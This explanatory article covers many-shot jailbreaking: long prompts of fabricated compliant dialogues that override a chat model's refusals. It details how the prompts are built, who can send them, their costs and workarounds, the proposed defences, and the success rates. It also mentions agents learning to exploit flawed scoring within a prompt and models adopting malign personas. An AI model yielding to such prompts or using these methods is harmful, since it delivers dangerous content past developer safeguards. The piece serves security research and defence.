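# Many-shot jailbreaking: how hundreds of fabricated dialogues in one prompt override a model's refusals

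## What is many-shot jailbreaking?

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on AI chat models. The attacker writes one very long prompt containing hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by a real harmful request. A model that would refuse that request if it were sent alone becomes much more likely to answer it. For a harmless example, suppose developers have trained a model never to discuss gardening. It declines when a user asks only about roses, but it answers if the user first pastes in 200 exchanges in which an assistant explains compost, pruning and tulip bulbs.

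A jailbreak is any method of getting round the safeguards that developers build into a language model. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) named the many-shot attack and measured its effect on models from several companies. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### How a chat model reads a conversation

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next and adding one token, which is on average a little shorter than an English word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a blog post that accompanied the paper, puts the usual window at the start of 2023 at about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A window of that size is too small for hundreds of full exchanges.

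A chat model continues text written in the form of a conversation. Markers called role tags show which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. When a user sends a message, the software around the model joins the conversation so far into a single text, ends it with the assistant's tag, and has the model continue it. The model receives its earlier replies only as text after an assistant tag, so a reply that someone else made up looks no different when placed after the same tag.

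Developers use safety training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. This combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from written examples of good replies, with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Both change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A helpful-only model has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Anil and colleagues used such a model, which Anthropic does not release, to write their invented exchanges.

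A model can also pick up a task with no change to its weights. If a prompt lists a dozen English words, each with its French equivalent, and ends on one more English word, the model will usually supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning and call each example a shot, hence "few-shot" and "many-shot". Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) increased the number of examples from a few to hundreds or thousands in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* and found significant gains on a wide variety of harmless tasks. In the attack, each shot is an invented question with its answer, and the final question, which the attacker wants answered, is the target request.

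Anthropic's post treats the attack as a special case of in-context learning. In the gardening example, the model learns a way of responding from the 200 exchanges. None of them has to mention roses, because the model already learned the facts about roses in its original training. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user who asks about roses in a new conversation gets a refusal.

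Researchers measure a jailbreak by sending many target requests and calculating the attack success rate, which is the share that get harmful answers. A grader, which may be another model or a fixed rule, labels each answer as a refusal or as harmful. For requests that a model ought to refuse, Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, as the grader and gave it about a dozen hand-labelled answers as examples. It matched their own labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers. That is accurate enough for the large effects in the paper, such as a rise from under 1% with one shot to 73% with 205 shots on requests that involve deception, but the grader's mistakes alone could produce a success rate of one or two per cent.

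### From a handful of examples to hundreds

The idea of steering a model with bad examples predates long prompts. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) sorts the jailbreaks then known by the level of language they exploit, from altered spelling up to role-play, and includes one called Few-shot Hacking. In its example, the model has to label sentences as positive or negative. The attacker labels a kind sentence "negative" and a hostile one "positive", then adds another kind sentence without a label. The false labels redefine the task, so a model that follows them labels the last sentence incorrectly.

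Unlike the 2024 attack, the illustration contains no forbidden question, and the model has no refusal to abandon. It counts as a jailbreak because Rao and colleagues use the word for any malicious text meant to make a model depart from its developers' intentions. In another of their examples, a user merely gets an English-to-Spanish translation program to produce Hindi. In both Few-shot Hacking and the later attack, examples in the prompt change what the model treats as the task.

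Wei and colleagues, also in 2023, came much closer to many-shot jailbreaking. Their In-Context Attack puts a few demonstrations of an assistant answering harmful requests before a new harmful request. They also proposed an In-Context Defense, which opens the prompt with demonstrations of refusal.

Cem Anil, who conceived and led the project, and his colleagues credit both papers and make a narrower claim for their own, that it studies what happens as the number of shots grows into the hundreds. They chose "many-shot" because "few-shot" suggests a short prompt, and by their analysis ordinary safety training is enough to stop the short version of the attack but not the long one. Anthropic likewise reports that the model will probably still refuse after one or a handful of invented exchanges. A developer who had tested only short prompts in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the problem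 was under control.

### Publication and disclosure

Anthropic released the paper and the post on 2 April 2024. It had already briefed other AI developers, shared the details in confidence with researchers at universities and competing companies, and put some mitigations in place on its own systems. After peer review, Anil and colleagues presented the paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The conference version adds that, once the researchers saw how well the attack worked, they met with many language model providers to disclose it and share what they had learned about mitigations.

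In computer security, people who find a flaw normally tell the affected companies first, and usually wait to publish until the vendor has a fix ready. Anthropic had no complete fix, and conceded in its post that the attack is "not trivial to deal with". It gave four reasons for publishing anyway.

Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing the attack. First, if more researchers know about the problem, somebody should find a remedy sooner. Second, Anthropic had already told many people in confidence and hoped to encourage a culture in which developers share such findings openly. Third, the attack would probably not have stayed secret. It is very simple, short versions of it were already in print, and long context windows were attracting a lot of attention, so somebody else was likely to find it soon if they had not already. Fourth, Anthropic judged that the models of early 2024 did not yet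 pose truly catastrophic risks but that later ones might, so it was better to work on jailbreaks before then.

The third reason is the strongest, because if it holds, withholding the paper would have given defenders very little extra time. It has some support. In *Jailbreaking research out of Anthropic*, a discussion thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user recalled that it had once been easy to make a model produce horrible things by priming it with a suitable dialogue, and another thought the finding "kind of obvious". Such remarks are easy to make once a result is out. The work of Agarwal and colleagues is better evidence. They were scaling harmless in-context learning to hundreds of examples at about the same time, and anyone who knew both their results and the In-Context Attack needed only to combine the two. The second reason is a weaker argument for publishing, since confidential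 briefings can continue without a public paper.

The paper's broader impacts statement is blunter about the risks than the post. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that malicious people can easily use the method against publicly available models. They add that openly available models with weak or removable safeguards might be used to generate even more effective versions of the attack. But they also say other researchers may work out why the attack succeeds and use that knowledge to build a defence. If no complete defence exists, which they accept is possible, they think the finding could be relevant to public policy.

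The researchers draw two lessons for developers. First, a longer context window had looked like an innocuous product update, but it opened a line of attack that nobody had examined before release. They recommend that companies have one team try to break even minor updates while another tries to secure them. Second, researchers already knew that a customer could undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, but many-shot jailbreaking gets a similar result with a prompt alone, which is simpler and cheaper.

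They concluded that the benefits of disclosure "currently outweigh" the risk of wide adoption. That judgement rests on conditions in 2024, when they believed few organisations used language models in high-stakes fields such as defence, healthcare or civil infrastructure. They expected that use to grow quickly and the models to become more capable. By the same reasoning, a comparable discovery in a later, more powerful model would need a fresh assessment, which could find that the risks of disclosure outweigh the benefits.

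### How it differs from similar attacks

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker sends a whole fabricated dialogue as a single query, and the model writes only the answer at the end. People sometimes also use "jailbreak" for a gradual conversation in which the user moves toward a forbidden subject by small steps. With the gardening model, such a user might ask about the weather, then about soil, then about what grows well in it. The model writes every reply in such a conversation and can refuse at any point.

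The difference affects who can stop the attack. A company that runs a chat website controls the record of each conversation and can keep users from inserting fake assistant turns. This doesn't stop a gradual conversation, because every turn is genuine. Long genuine conversations can go wrong even without a deliberate attack. Anil and colleagues cite Sydney, the model behind Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose behaviour drifted over long exchanges until Microsoft limited their length.

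Indirect prompt injection is also a different attack. Someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will later read on another person's behalf. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a seed catalogue that contains a hidden instruction to recommend a particular brand. The attacker is a third party and the user is innocent, whereas in many-shot jailbreaking the attacker is the person who sends the prompt.

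A many-shot prompt also doesn't need to contain any command. Rao and colleagues describe attacks that use a direct order to ignore earlier instructions, and others that repeat one demand over and over, as if pleading. A many-shot prompt instead repeats a pattern across different questions, without any instruction for the model to set its rules aside, so a filter that searches for suspicious orders would find none.

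Many-shot jailbreaking could still overlap with attacks that use hidden text. Anil and colleagues offer an educated guess that an adversary might plant harmful material in a legitimate-looking textbook. A user might then load the book into a long context window without checking it, and the material could alter the model's behaviour undetected. If the material took the form of example exchanges, the user would unknowingly be sending a many-shot attack.

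## Why did the attack need long context windows?

Hundreds of full-length exchanges take up tens of thousands of tokens, and until May 2023 the major chat models couldn't accept prompts that long. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues built from openly harmful requests ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, about the length of *The Great Gatsby*. In early 2023, an attacker would typically have run out of room after a dozen such exchanges, and the attack almost never worked with so few in the 2024 tests.

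### From 4,000 tokens to a million

ChatGPT still had a window of 4,000 tokens in May 2023, according to the news report *Anthropic Generative AI Claude Expands From 9K to 100K Tokens* (2023). Claude's window held 9,000 tokens until 11 May, when Anthropic raised the limit to 100,000, or around 75,000 words. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023), describes a test in which staff gave a Claude model the whole of *The Great Gatsby*, with one line changed to make the narrator a software engineer at Anthropic, and asked what was different. The model answered correctly in 22 seconds. Such recall matters for the attack because a model that overlooked most of a long prompt would also overlook most of an attacker's examples.

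Developers then began competing on window size. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with a 128,000-token window, and on 21 November 2023 Anthropic replied with a 200,000-token window, which it called "industry-leading" in *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023). Simon Willison (2023), a software developer with a widely read blog, remarked that Claude had lost "one of its key differentiators" to GPT-4 Turbo and regained it with the new version.

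Google went further in February 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its window was 128,000 tokens in practice, with a million as an experimental feature, according to TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers*. Google later offered two million, according to its developer guide *Long context*. For the upper end of the range, Anil and colleagues cite Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5, which describes tests on inputs of up to 10 million tokens. When Anthropic published the attack in April 2024, a million-token window was about 250 times the normal size fifteen months earlier.

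Since then, the leading developers have mostly kept their context windows near a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill only 922,000. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, lists the same limits for the version OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, takes a million tokens according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, and the news site EconoTimes (2026) found the same figure for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in a cloud provider's catalogue. In mid-2026 Google advertised 1,048,576 input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026) by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

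A few companies offer more. Subquadratic, a small developer, announced a four-million-token window on 2 December 2026 in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*. But the bigger change since 2024 is that more users have access to long windows. A million-token window was an experimental feature then. It is now the default on many Claude models, at the standard price per token, according to Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation.

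### How many shots fit

The 70,000-token prompts contained 205 shots, so each shot averaged about 340 tokens, or a few paragraphs of question and answer. The number of shots that fit in a context window is slightly lower than the window's length divided by this average, because the target request and the model's answer also need space.

| Window in tokens | A model with that window | Shots of about 340 tokens |
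|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | Llama 2 70B | 12 |
| 9,000 | Claude before 11 May 2023 | 26 |
| 100,000 | Claude after 11 May 2023 | 290 |
| 200,000 | Claude 2.1 | 590 |
| 1,000,000 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,900 |
| 10,000,000 | Gemini 1.5 in Google's research tests | 29,000 |

In their tests on Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues roughly doubled the number of shots at each step. Eight shots take about 2,700 tokens and fit in the smallest window in the table, but sixteen take about 5,500 and don't. With eight, the model gave harmful answers to between 0 and 1.2% of requests, depending on the category, which is within the grader's margin of error. No category passed 10% until 32 shots, which take about 11,000 tokens, more than Claude could take in before May 2023. With 205 shots, the rates ranged from 39% to 73% across categories.

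So someone could have tried every full-length prompt that fit in an early-2023 context window and found almost nothing. The weakness may already have existed, hidden by the small window. But these measurements come from Claude 2.0, which already had the larger window. Earlier models may have had weaker safety training and complied after fewer shots, as the success of few-shot attacks in 2023 suggests.

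The figure of 2,900 shots at the other end of the table can't be used to predict how well such a prompt would work. The success rate was still rising at 70,000 tokens, the length of the longest prompts Anil and colleagues tested, and a million-token window has room for about fourteen times as many shots as those prompts contained. But models also use very long inputs less well. Anthropic warns customers about "context rot", a decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows, which could weaken the effect of the later examples. Whether a long prompt weakens refusals regardless of what it contains is a separate question.

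Price does little to discourage long prompts. TrustList puts GPT-6.2 Astra's input price at $8 per million tokens, so a 70,000-token prompt costs about 56 cents. OpenAI doubles the input price for requests above 272,000 tokens, but filling all 922,000 input tokens would still cost about $15, before the charge for the answer.

### Short examples in small windows

The space a prompt needs is the number of shots multiplied by their average length, so an attacker who uses very short shots can fit many of them in a small context window.

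Anil and colleagues' personality tests, for example, consist of yes-or-no questions about things that a person with a malign trait, such as psychopathy, would endorse. The researchers report that around 128 shots were enough to make all five models they compared adopt the behaviour, with psychopathic answers close to 100% of the time. One of the five was Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta with a window of 4,096 tokens. That window can fit 128 shots if they average no more than 32 tokens each, which is about the length of a one-sentence question and a one-word answer. It would hold only a dozen of the 340-token shots. The researchers note that Llama 2's window still limited how many shots they could use, while they could test the other models with more.

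Getting the model to insult users didn't take many examples either. In another test, Anil and colleagues filled the prompt with rude replies to ordinary questions on topics such as Cantonese opera or buying a guitar. After about eight examples, Claude 2.0 answered more than half of new questions with an insult. Many of the rude replies were only a sentence or two long, so such a prompt could have fitted into the context windows of early 2023.

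The attack therefore needed a long context window only when each example had to contain a full answer, such as a set of instructions or a plan for a disinformation campaign, and when the model resisted the first dozen or so examples. These cases also have the most potential for harm, because a full answer can give the attacker something to use, while a "yes" on a personality test only shows that the model's behaviour has shifted.

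Anthropic reports that combining many-shot jailbreaking with other published jailbreaks shortens the prompt an attacker needs. A context window too short for the attack alone may therefore still be long enough for a combined attack.

### What a shorter window would cost

In its post, Anthropic calls limiting the context window the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but the limit would have to be severe. Cutting a million-token window in half would still leave room for more than 1,400 full-length shots. To stay below the point where success rates on Claude 2.0 began to climb, a developer would need a cap of roughly 10,000 tokens, close to the limit Anthropic removed in May 2023. Even then, the results for Llama 2 suggest that prompts made of yes/no questions would still work, so preventing the attack entirely would require a window smaller than Llama 2's.

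A limit that tight would also remove the benefits of giving a model many legitimate examples. Anil and colleagues tested ordinary in-context learning on six public sets of harmless questions, covering topics including trivia, logical reasoning and common sense. The model assigned higher probability to the correct answers as the number of examples grew, and the improvement followed the same kind of curve as the attack. They add that Agarwal and colleagues and other groups found that returns often diminish only after a very large number of examples.

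Suppose a city council wants a model to sort residents' letters into its own 60 categories. If each letter and its label take 100 tokens, a 4,000-token window holds 40 examples, fewer than one per category. A 100,000-token window holds 1,000, or about 17 per category. The council can paste in letters its staff have already sorted and start work the same day, without training a model.

Fine-tuning could do a similar job for some models, but OpenAI doesn't offer it for GPT-6 Astra, so a customer who wants to teach that model a task by example has to put the examples in the prompt. Google presents this kind of learning as an advantage of its products. Google's *Long context* tells developers that Gemini models are "much more capable of in-context learning" because Google designed them for long inputs. If the attack is a special case of in-context learning, as Anthropic believes, it exploits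 the same ability that Google advertises.

Most customers, though, want long windows for reading documents. When Anthropic introduced the 100,000-token window, the company suggested using it for financial statements, legislation, annual reports, legal documents, developer manuals and whole codebases. It also pointed to a partner company that had transcribed a long podcast into 58,000 words and asked Claude questions about it. Anthropic said that by November 2023 its users were asking for even longer windows.

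Google lists several ways developers coped with small context windows: they summarised earlier text when the window was nearly full, filtered the prompt to save tokens, or kept documents in a database and retrieved only the passages that seemed relevant. Each method leaves out material that might matter. Google now recommends putting everything into the window by default.

AI agents have made a return to short windows even less realistic. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web search or a code editor. According to Anthropic, the instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's reasoning all count towards a Claude model's window. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model can now handle longer prompts* reports the company's view that a large window helps with long coding tasks because the model can keep track of all its previous steps. With a window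 of 10,000 tokens, an agent could lose track of its early work after opening a few files.

Anil and colleagues considered limiting the context window but rejected the idea because it would make models less useful. Their judgement is easier to defend now than it was in 2024, since many more products depend on long inputs. A cap would restrict every customer, though only a small number of people would ever send a many-shot prompt.

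### A product update that opened an attack

Anthropic expanded Claude's context window on 11 May 2023 and published the attack nearly eleven months later, on 2 April 2024. Throughout that time, customers with direct access to the model could send prompts long enough for the attack to work. The announcement of the larger window listed business uses but no new risks, and the researchers later said the update had looked innocuous.

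Developers can easily underestimate the risk of a longer context window, because repeating the old safety tests after the update will give the old results. The new risk comes from prompts that were too long for the old window, so those tests don't include them. Anil and colleagues add that long inputs can differ from the training data in so many ways that it is difficult to train a model to behave safely on all of them, or to check that it does.

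The researchers chose many-shot jailbreaking as a "fruit-fly" for the wider problem of the dangers of long context windows, meaning a simple case that is easy to study in the laboratory. They also made educated guesses about other dangers. An agent that receives rewards during a task might learn from them, within a single prompt, to exploit a flaw in its scoring, and this could override its safety training. A model that knows too little to help someone make a dangerous biochemical might be able to help if its window contained several textbooks. Long texts could also make it easier to hide a secret message in harmless-looking prose. The researchers didn't test any of these possibilities. A developer who tested a longer window only against many-shot prompts wouldn't detect any of them.

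## How is the prompt built, and who can send it?

A many-shot prompt takes little skill to build. Sending it is harder for people using an ordinary chat website, because the site doesn't let them write the assistant's side of a conversation.

### Assembling the examples

Anil and colleagues began with the usage policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for their models. They sorted forbidden uses into four categories and had their helpful-only model write about 2,500 questions per category that a chat model ought to refuse, 10,000 in all. They then read 200 randomly chosen questions from each category to confirm that a direct answer could do harm. The helpful-only model also wrote the answers.

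The other tests needed less writing. For the insult test, the researchers took 568 harmless questions that people had written for an earlier training project, had the helpful-only model answer them rudely, and checked by hand that the replies were insulting. For the personality test, they used an existing public set of yes-or-no questions.

The next step was to put the pairs in random order and mark each question as the user's and each answer as the assistant's, so that the collection read like the record of one long conversation. They put the target request at the end and sent the whole text as one query. With the gardening model, a prompt of 200 shots would have this layout:

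| Part of the prompt | Under the user's tag | Under the assistant's tag |
|---|---|---|
| Shot 1 | A question about compost | An invented answer about compost |
| Shot 2 | A question about pruning | An invented answer about pruning |
| Shots 3 to 200 | Questions about bulbs, hedges, lawns and so on | An invented answer to each |
| Target request | A question about roses | Nothing yet: the model writes this answer |

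The attacker supplies everything in the table except the final answer. In the standard version, the target request comes from the same category as the examples. The researchers also tried mismatched topics and altered role tags.

To compare prompts of different lengths fairly, the researchers made one long sequence of shuffled question-and-answer pairs and shortened it by cutting examples from the beginning. A 64-shot prompt therefore contained the last 64 examples of the 128-shot prompt and ended with the same target request, so an easier final request couldn't explain any higher success rate for the longer prompt.

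### Why the model can't check the history

In most chat systems, the transcript sent with each new question is the model's only record of the conversation, according to *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), a paper on conversations that users can edit. The model therefore can't remember, as a person usually could, that it never said the words a forged transcript attributes to it. The transcript reaches the model as one stream of tokens, including role tags, which show which speaker a passage is assigned to but don't prove who wrote it.

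OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* has a harmless example of an invented assistant turn. The developer writes the user's opening line of a knock-knock joke, the assistant's "Who's there?" and the user's reply, "Orange", and sends all three in one request. The model then continues the joke.

Developers have good reasons to write or change the assistant's turns. A tutoring app might open every lesson with the same greeting. A developer might also shorten a long history, correct a mistaken reply, or move a conversation from one company's model to another's. Providers benefit too, because a company that stores no conversations can send each request to any free machine without first looking up the earlier conversation.

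### Who could send it in 2024

Anil and colleagues state that the plain attack requires access to an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send requests to the model. Users of the public chat services ChatGPT and Claude.ai could not insert an invented dialogue because they could write only their own turns.

That requirement rules out people who know only the chat website, but it does little to stop anyone determined, because providers routinely sell API access to outside developers. People who download an openly available model such as Llama 2 don't need an API, because they control the whole input on their own computers.

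Users could also try to get around the websites' restriction by typing an imitation of a long conversation into a single message. The genuine role tags would mark all of it as the user's words, including the fake replies. But the researchers say only that the attack "without bells and whistles" needs an API, and in their tests it still worked when they changed the role tags. The restriction may therefore protect websites less than it seems to.

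### What providers have changed since

Anthropic's API still has the same default as when the attack became public. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Request and response examples for the Messages API* told developers to send the full history with every request and allowed them to include "synthetic" assistant messages. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* still tells them that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". An optional beta feature now stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers, so developers who use it need to send only the new messages. A stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

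OpenAI and Google now offer APIs that can store the conversation on their own servers. The news site VentureBeat dates the shift to March 2025, when OpenAI introduced its Responses API. Google followed with its Interactions API. With either one, a developer can send a new message and the previous response's identifier, and the company's server fills in the earlier conversation. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, while Google keeps them for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others.

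When the server fills in the history, the caller can't rewrite the model's earlier replies. But Google and OpenAI both still accept histories that developers supply. Google offers a mode in which the developer sends the whole conversation each time, and it still supports its older interface. At OpenAI, even a stored conversation can start with invented replies, because *Create a conversation* lets developers add up to 20 items at a time, including messages under the assistant's role. It describes these messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model".

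The companies seem to have made these changes mainly for convenience. VentureBeat reports that developers of complex agents previously had to send megabytes of history back and forth. Google recommends its new interface for simpler code, lower costs and long-running tasks. None of this requires blocking forged histories, so it isn't surprising that the older method remains available.

Anthropic used to let developers write the beginning of the model's next answer, known as a prefill, and have the model continue from there. Its models newer than Claude 4.5 don't accept prefills, and the API returns an error. This restriction applies only to an assistant message at the very end of a request. In the gardening example, an attacker could no longer write the opening words of the answer about roses, but could still include the 200 invented answers before it.

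### Would signed replies stop it?

Russinovich and Salem, both at Microsoft, propose two ways to stop callers from forging a conversation's history in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025). The first is for providers to keep the history on their own servers, though the researchers warn that storing every user's chats could be expensive. In a blog post of the same title (2025), Microsoft gives ChatGPT and its own Copilot as examples of systems that already do this.

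The other proposal is a cryptographic signature, which Russinovich and Salem expect to scale better. The provider's server uses a secret key to calculate a code from the text of each model reply, and sends the code with the reply. When the developer later returns the conversation, the server checks that the text and code still match. An attacker can't produce a valid code for an altered or invented reply without the key.

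If a provider required a signature on every assistant turn, the standard many-shot prompt would stop working. The attacker would need hundreds of harmful answers signed by the provider and could get them only by having the target model write them, but a model that refuses such requests would produce few.

Providers already sign or encrypt some of what their models produce, but these protections don't cover the invented answers in a many-shot prompt, which are ordinary text from supposed earlier turns. Anthropic attaches a signature to the block that holds Claude's reasoning before an answer. In the sample response in its documentation, the answer has no signature. OpenAI likewise returns encrypted reasoning for developers to send back. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, the company strictly checks signatures only on function calls, which are a model's requests to use a tool such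 as a flight tracker, and only within the current turn. A developer who omits the signature from ordinary text gets no error.

*VCT* (2026) proposes a system for proving what was said in a conversation with a model. It guards against users who fabricate context to blame a provider for a bad answer, and against providers who alter their own records. An exchange enters the record only after the server has returned the model's answer, so an invented exchange cannot be added. The system is meant to let other people verify a conversation, and it could hinder a many-shot attack only if the provider also refused unverified histories.

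Requiring signatures everywhere would also inconvenience honest developers, who could no longer write example replies under the assistant's tag, correct a mistake in the history or bring in a conversation from a competitor's model. That restriction may be reasonable for a service that handles dangerous subjects, but it would rule out a practice that Anthropic and OpenAI both document for their customers.

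Even then, signatures would protect only the text under the assistant's tag. An attacker could still put an imitation conversation under the user's tag, which needs no signature. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that language models identify the speaker more by how the text sounds than by its role tag. A provider that secured the tags would therefore still need another defence against imitation, such as a filter on incoming prompts.

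Openly available models are even harder to protect. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model, so that it rejects any history without a valid code. Microsoft concedes that the problem is difficult to solve completely for these models, because people who run them can change the inputs freely.

### What it costs an attacker

Writing the examples is the largest task, since the longest prompts ran to roughly 50,000 words. Anil and colleagues say people could write such prompts entirely by hand, but a helpful-only model makes it far quicker. They note that an openly available model could also work, so lacking access to Anthropic's isn't much of an obstacle.

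An attacker who has a helpful-only model already has a model that answers harmful requests, so the attack is useful only to the extent that the target gives better answers. For example, a small, unrestricted model might be able to explain compost but give bad advice about roses. The attacker could use its answers about compost as the examples in the prompt, then ask a more capable model about roses.

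Once the examples exist, the attacker can reuse them with a different target request each time. The main expense is then input tokens, which cost about 56 cents for each 70,000-token prompt to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anil and colleagues sampled 512 requests per category, and sending that many prompts of this length would cost about $290, before charges for the answers. Storing the conversation on the provider's servers doesn't remove the expense, because OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens again with each new response.

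Lack of knowledge about the harmful subject can be a more serious limit. Anil and colleagues give the case of someone who wants help building a biological weapon but can't write a standard many-shot prompt on the subject because they have no such information to put in the examples. A helpful-only model might supply the information, but only if it can produce it. The limit therefore matters most for rare and dangerous expertise, unless examples from other subjects work instead.

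## How often did it work in the 2024 experiments?

Anil and colleagues ran three tests. In the hardest, the attack reached success rates of 39% to 73% on Claude 2.0 with 205 examples. It worked better in the other two, where the model only had to insult the user or answer yes-or-no questions as someone with a malign personality would. But the personality questions are the only test they report for other companies' models.

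### Three tests and their graders

The helpful-only model wrote roughly 2,500 malicious questions in each category, working from a description of the forbidden uses and about three samples. The categories are broad. The deception category covers disinformation campaigns, fake reviews, pyramid schemes, secretly tracking people and passing off generated text as one's own. A single success rate therefore averages over requests that vary widely in seriousness.

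The paper's description of the dataset also lists abusive or fraudulent content as one of the four categories, but its results list discrimination instead. It isn't entirely clear which requests the discrimination figures cover.

The grader was 98% accurate for these requests, but Anil and colleagues don't say how many of the 2,000 hand-labelled answers were harmful. If only 100 were, a grader that called every answer a refusal would have scored 95%. The grader's accuracy on harmful answers alone could therefore be well below 98%.

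The main trait in the personality test was psychopathy, but the researchers also tested for narcissism, Machiavellianism, the belief that the ends justify the means, and a drive to acquire resources, using 2,000 questions for each. *PICLe* (2024), a paper on making models adopt personas, includes similar items. The psychopathic answer is yes to a statement that other people's feelings are unimportant and no to one expressing remorse after hurting people. In a test that mixes both kinds of statement, a model can't score 100% by agreeing with everything, and random guessing would score about 50%.

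For the insult test, the researchers asked Claude 2.0 whether each reply contained anything "rude, mean or irreverent". They adjusted the question's wording by hand but give no accuracy figure for it. The criterion is loose, since a flippant joke could count as irreverent. But the invented replies in the prompt were full of swearing, so replies that imitated them would be easy to classify.

### Malicious requests to Claude 2.0

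The first version of the paper, from April 2024, showed these results only as a graph. The conference version gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer at each prompt length:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
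| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

With one example (the top row), the rate was below 1% in every category, so Claude 2.0 would normally refuse these requests and the grader seldom mistook a refusal for a harmful answer. If the grader made more mistakes than its 98% score suggests, it probably missed harmful answers, and the true rates would be higher than those in the table.

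Deceptive requests were the first to get through, succeeding 6% of the time at 16 shots. The success rate rose by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the category, between 32 and 64 shots, and again between 64 and 128.

Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in the harmful response rate, and the results for three of the four categories support them. Between 128 and 205 shots, the rate rose by 21 points for deception, 18 for illegal or regulated goods and 10 for violence. For discrimination it rose by only 3 points, after rising by 31 between 64 and 128 shots. One small rise can't establish that the curve had flattened, especially since 205 is well short of double 128, but it is only weak evidence that the discrimination rate would have kept climbing.

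At 205 shots, the largest number in the table, Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer to about six in ten violent or hateful requests. Some summaries of the work are more absolute. One caption in the paper says that the attack fails completely with 5 shots and "works consistently" with 256, which Anthropic gives as the largest number tested.

The low rates at the top of the table are also less reassuring than they look, because an attacker can try again. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that an attempt with a 1% chance of success has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent tries. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model, 100 times each without any jailbreak. Half the requests succeeded at least once, according to a grader that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Anil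 and colleagues' published procedure builds one prompt per request at each length, so their table probably understates how often a persistent attacker could succeed.

The two percentages in the bottom row aren't enough to show that Anthropic had protected Claude 2.0 better against violence than against deception. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a success rate depends on which requests the testers chose and what they counted as success, as well as on the model. They liken comparing rates that measure different things to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment.

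Suppose two teams test the model that won't discuss gardening. One asks which roses smell nicest, and the other asks for detailed instructions on grafting. The first team might record a higher success rate even if the developers had trained the model equally hard to refuse both. Similarly, the helpful-only model may have written milder questions about deception than about violence. This problem doesn't affect comparisons down a column, because the final requests are the same at every prompt length. The rise in success rate with the number of shots is therefore much better established than the ranking of the categories.

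### Insults and personality questions

Claude 2.0 gave insulting responses more than 50% of the time after about eight examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. With eight examples, the malicious requests had produced harmful answers at most 1.2% of the time. The gap is plausible because developers have more reason to train a model against giving dangerous instructions than against insulting users. The looser grading may also explain some of the difference.

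On the personality questions, Claude 2.0 came close to 100% beyond 128 shots for psychopathy and the four other traits. Guessing would give about 50% on evenly mixed questions, so the figures for shorter prompts mean less than in the other tests, but a rate near 100% is hard to explain unless the model had picked up the pattern.

These two tests are good evidence that a long run of examples can change how a model behaves across different tasks. They are weaker evidence of danger, because success on the personality test is a poor guide to how often a model will give harmful instructions. Claude 2.0 answered nearly every personality question like a psychopath, but at 128 shots it gave harmful answers to 29% of violent or hateful requests.

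### The five-model comparison

Anil and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B, a small open model from the French company Mistral. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author from Stanford University, ran tests on the open models. All five models adopted the psychopathic answers after about 128 shots. They differ greatly in size and come from four developers, so the weakness can't be a quirk of how Anthropic trains Claude.

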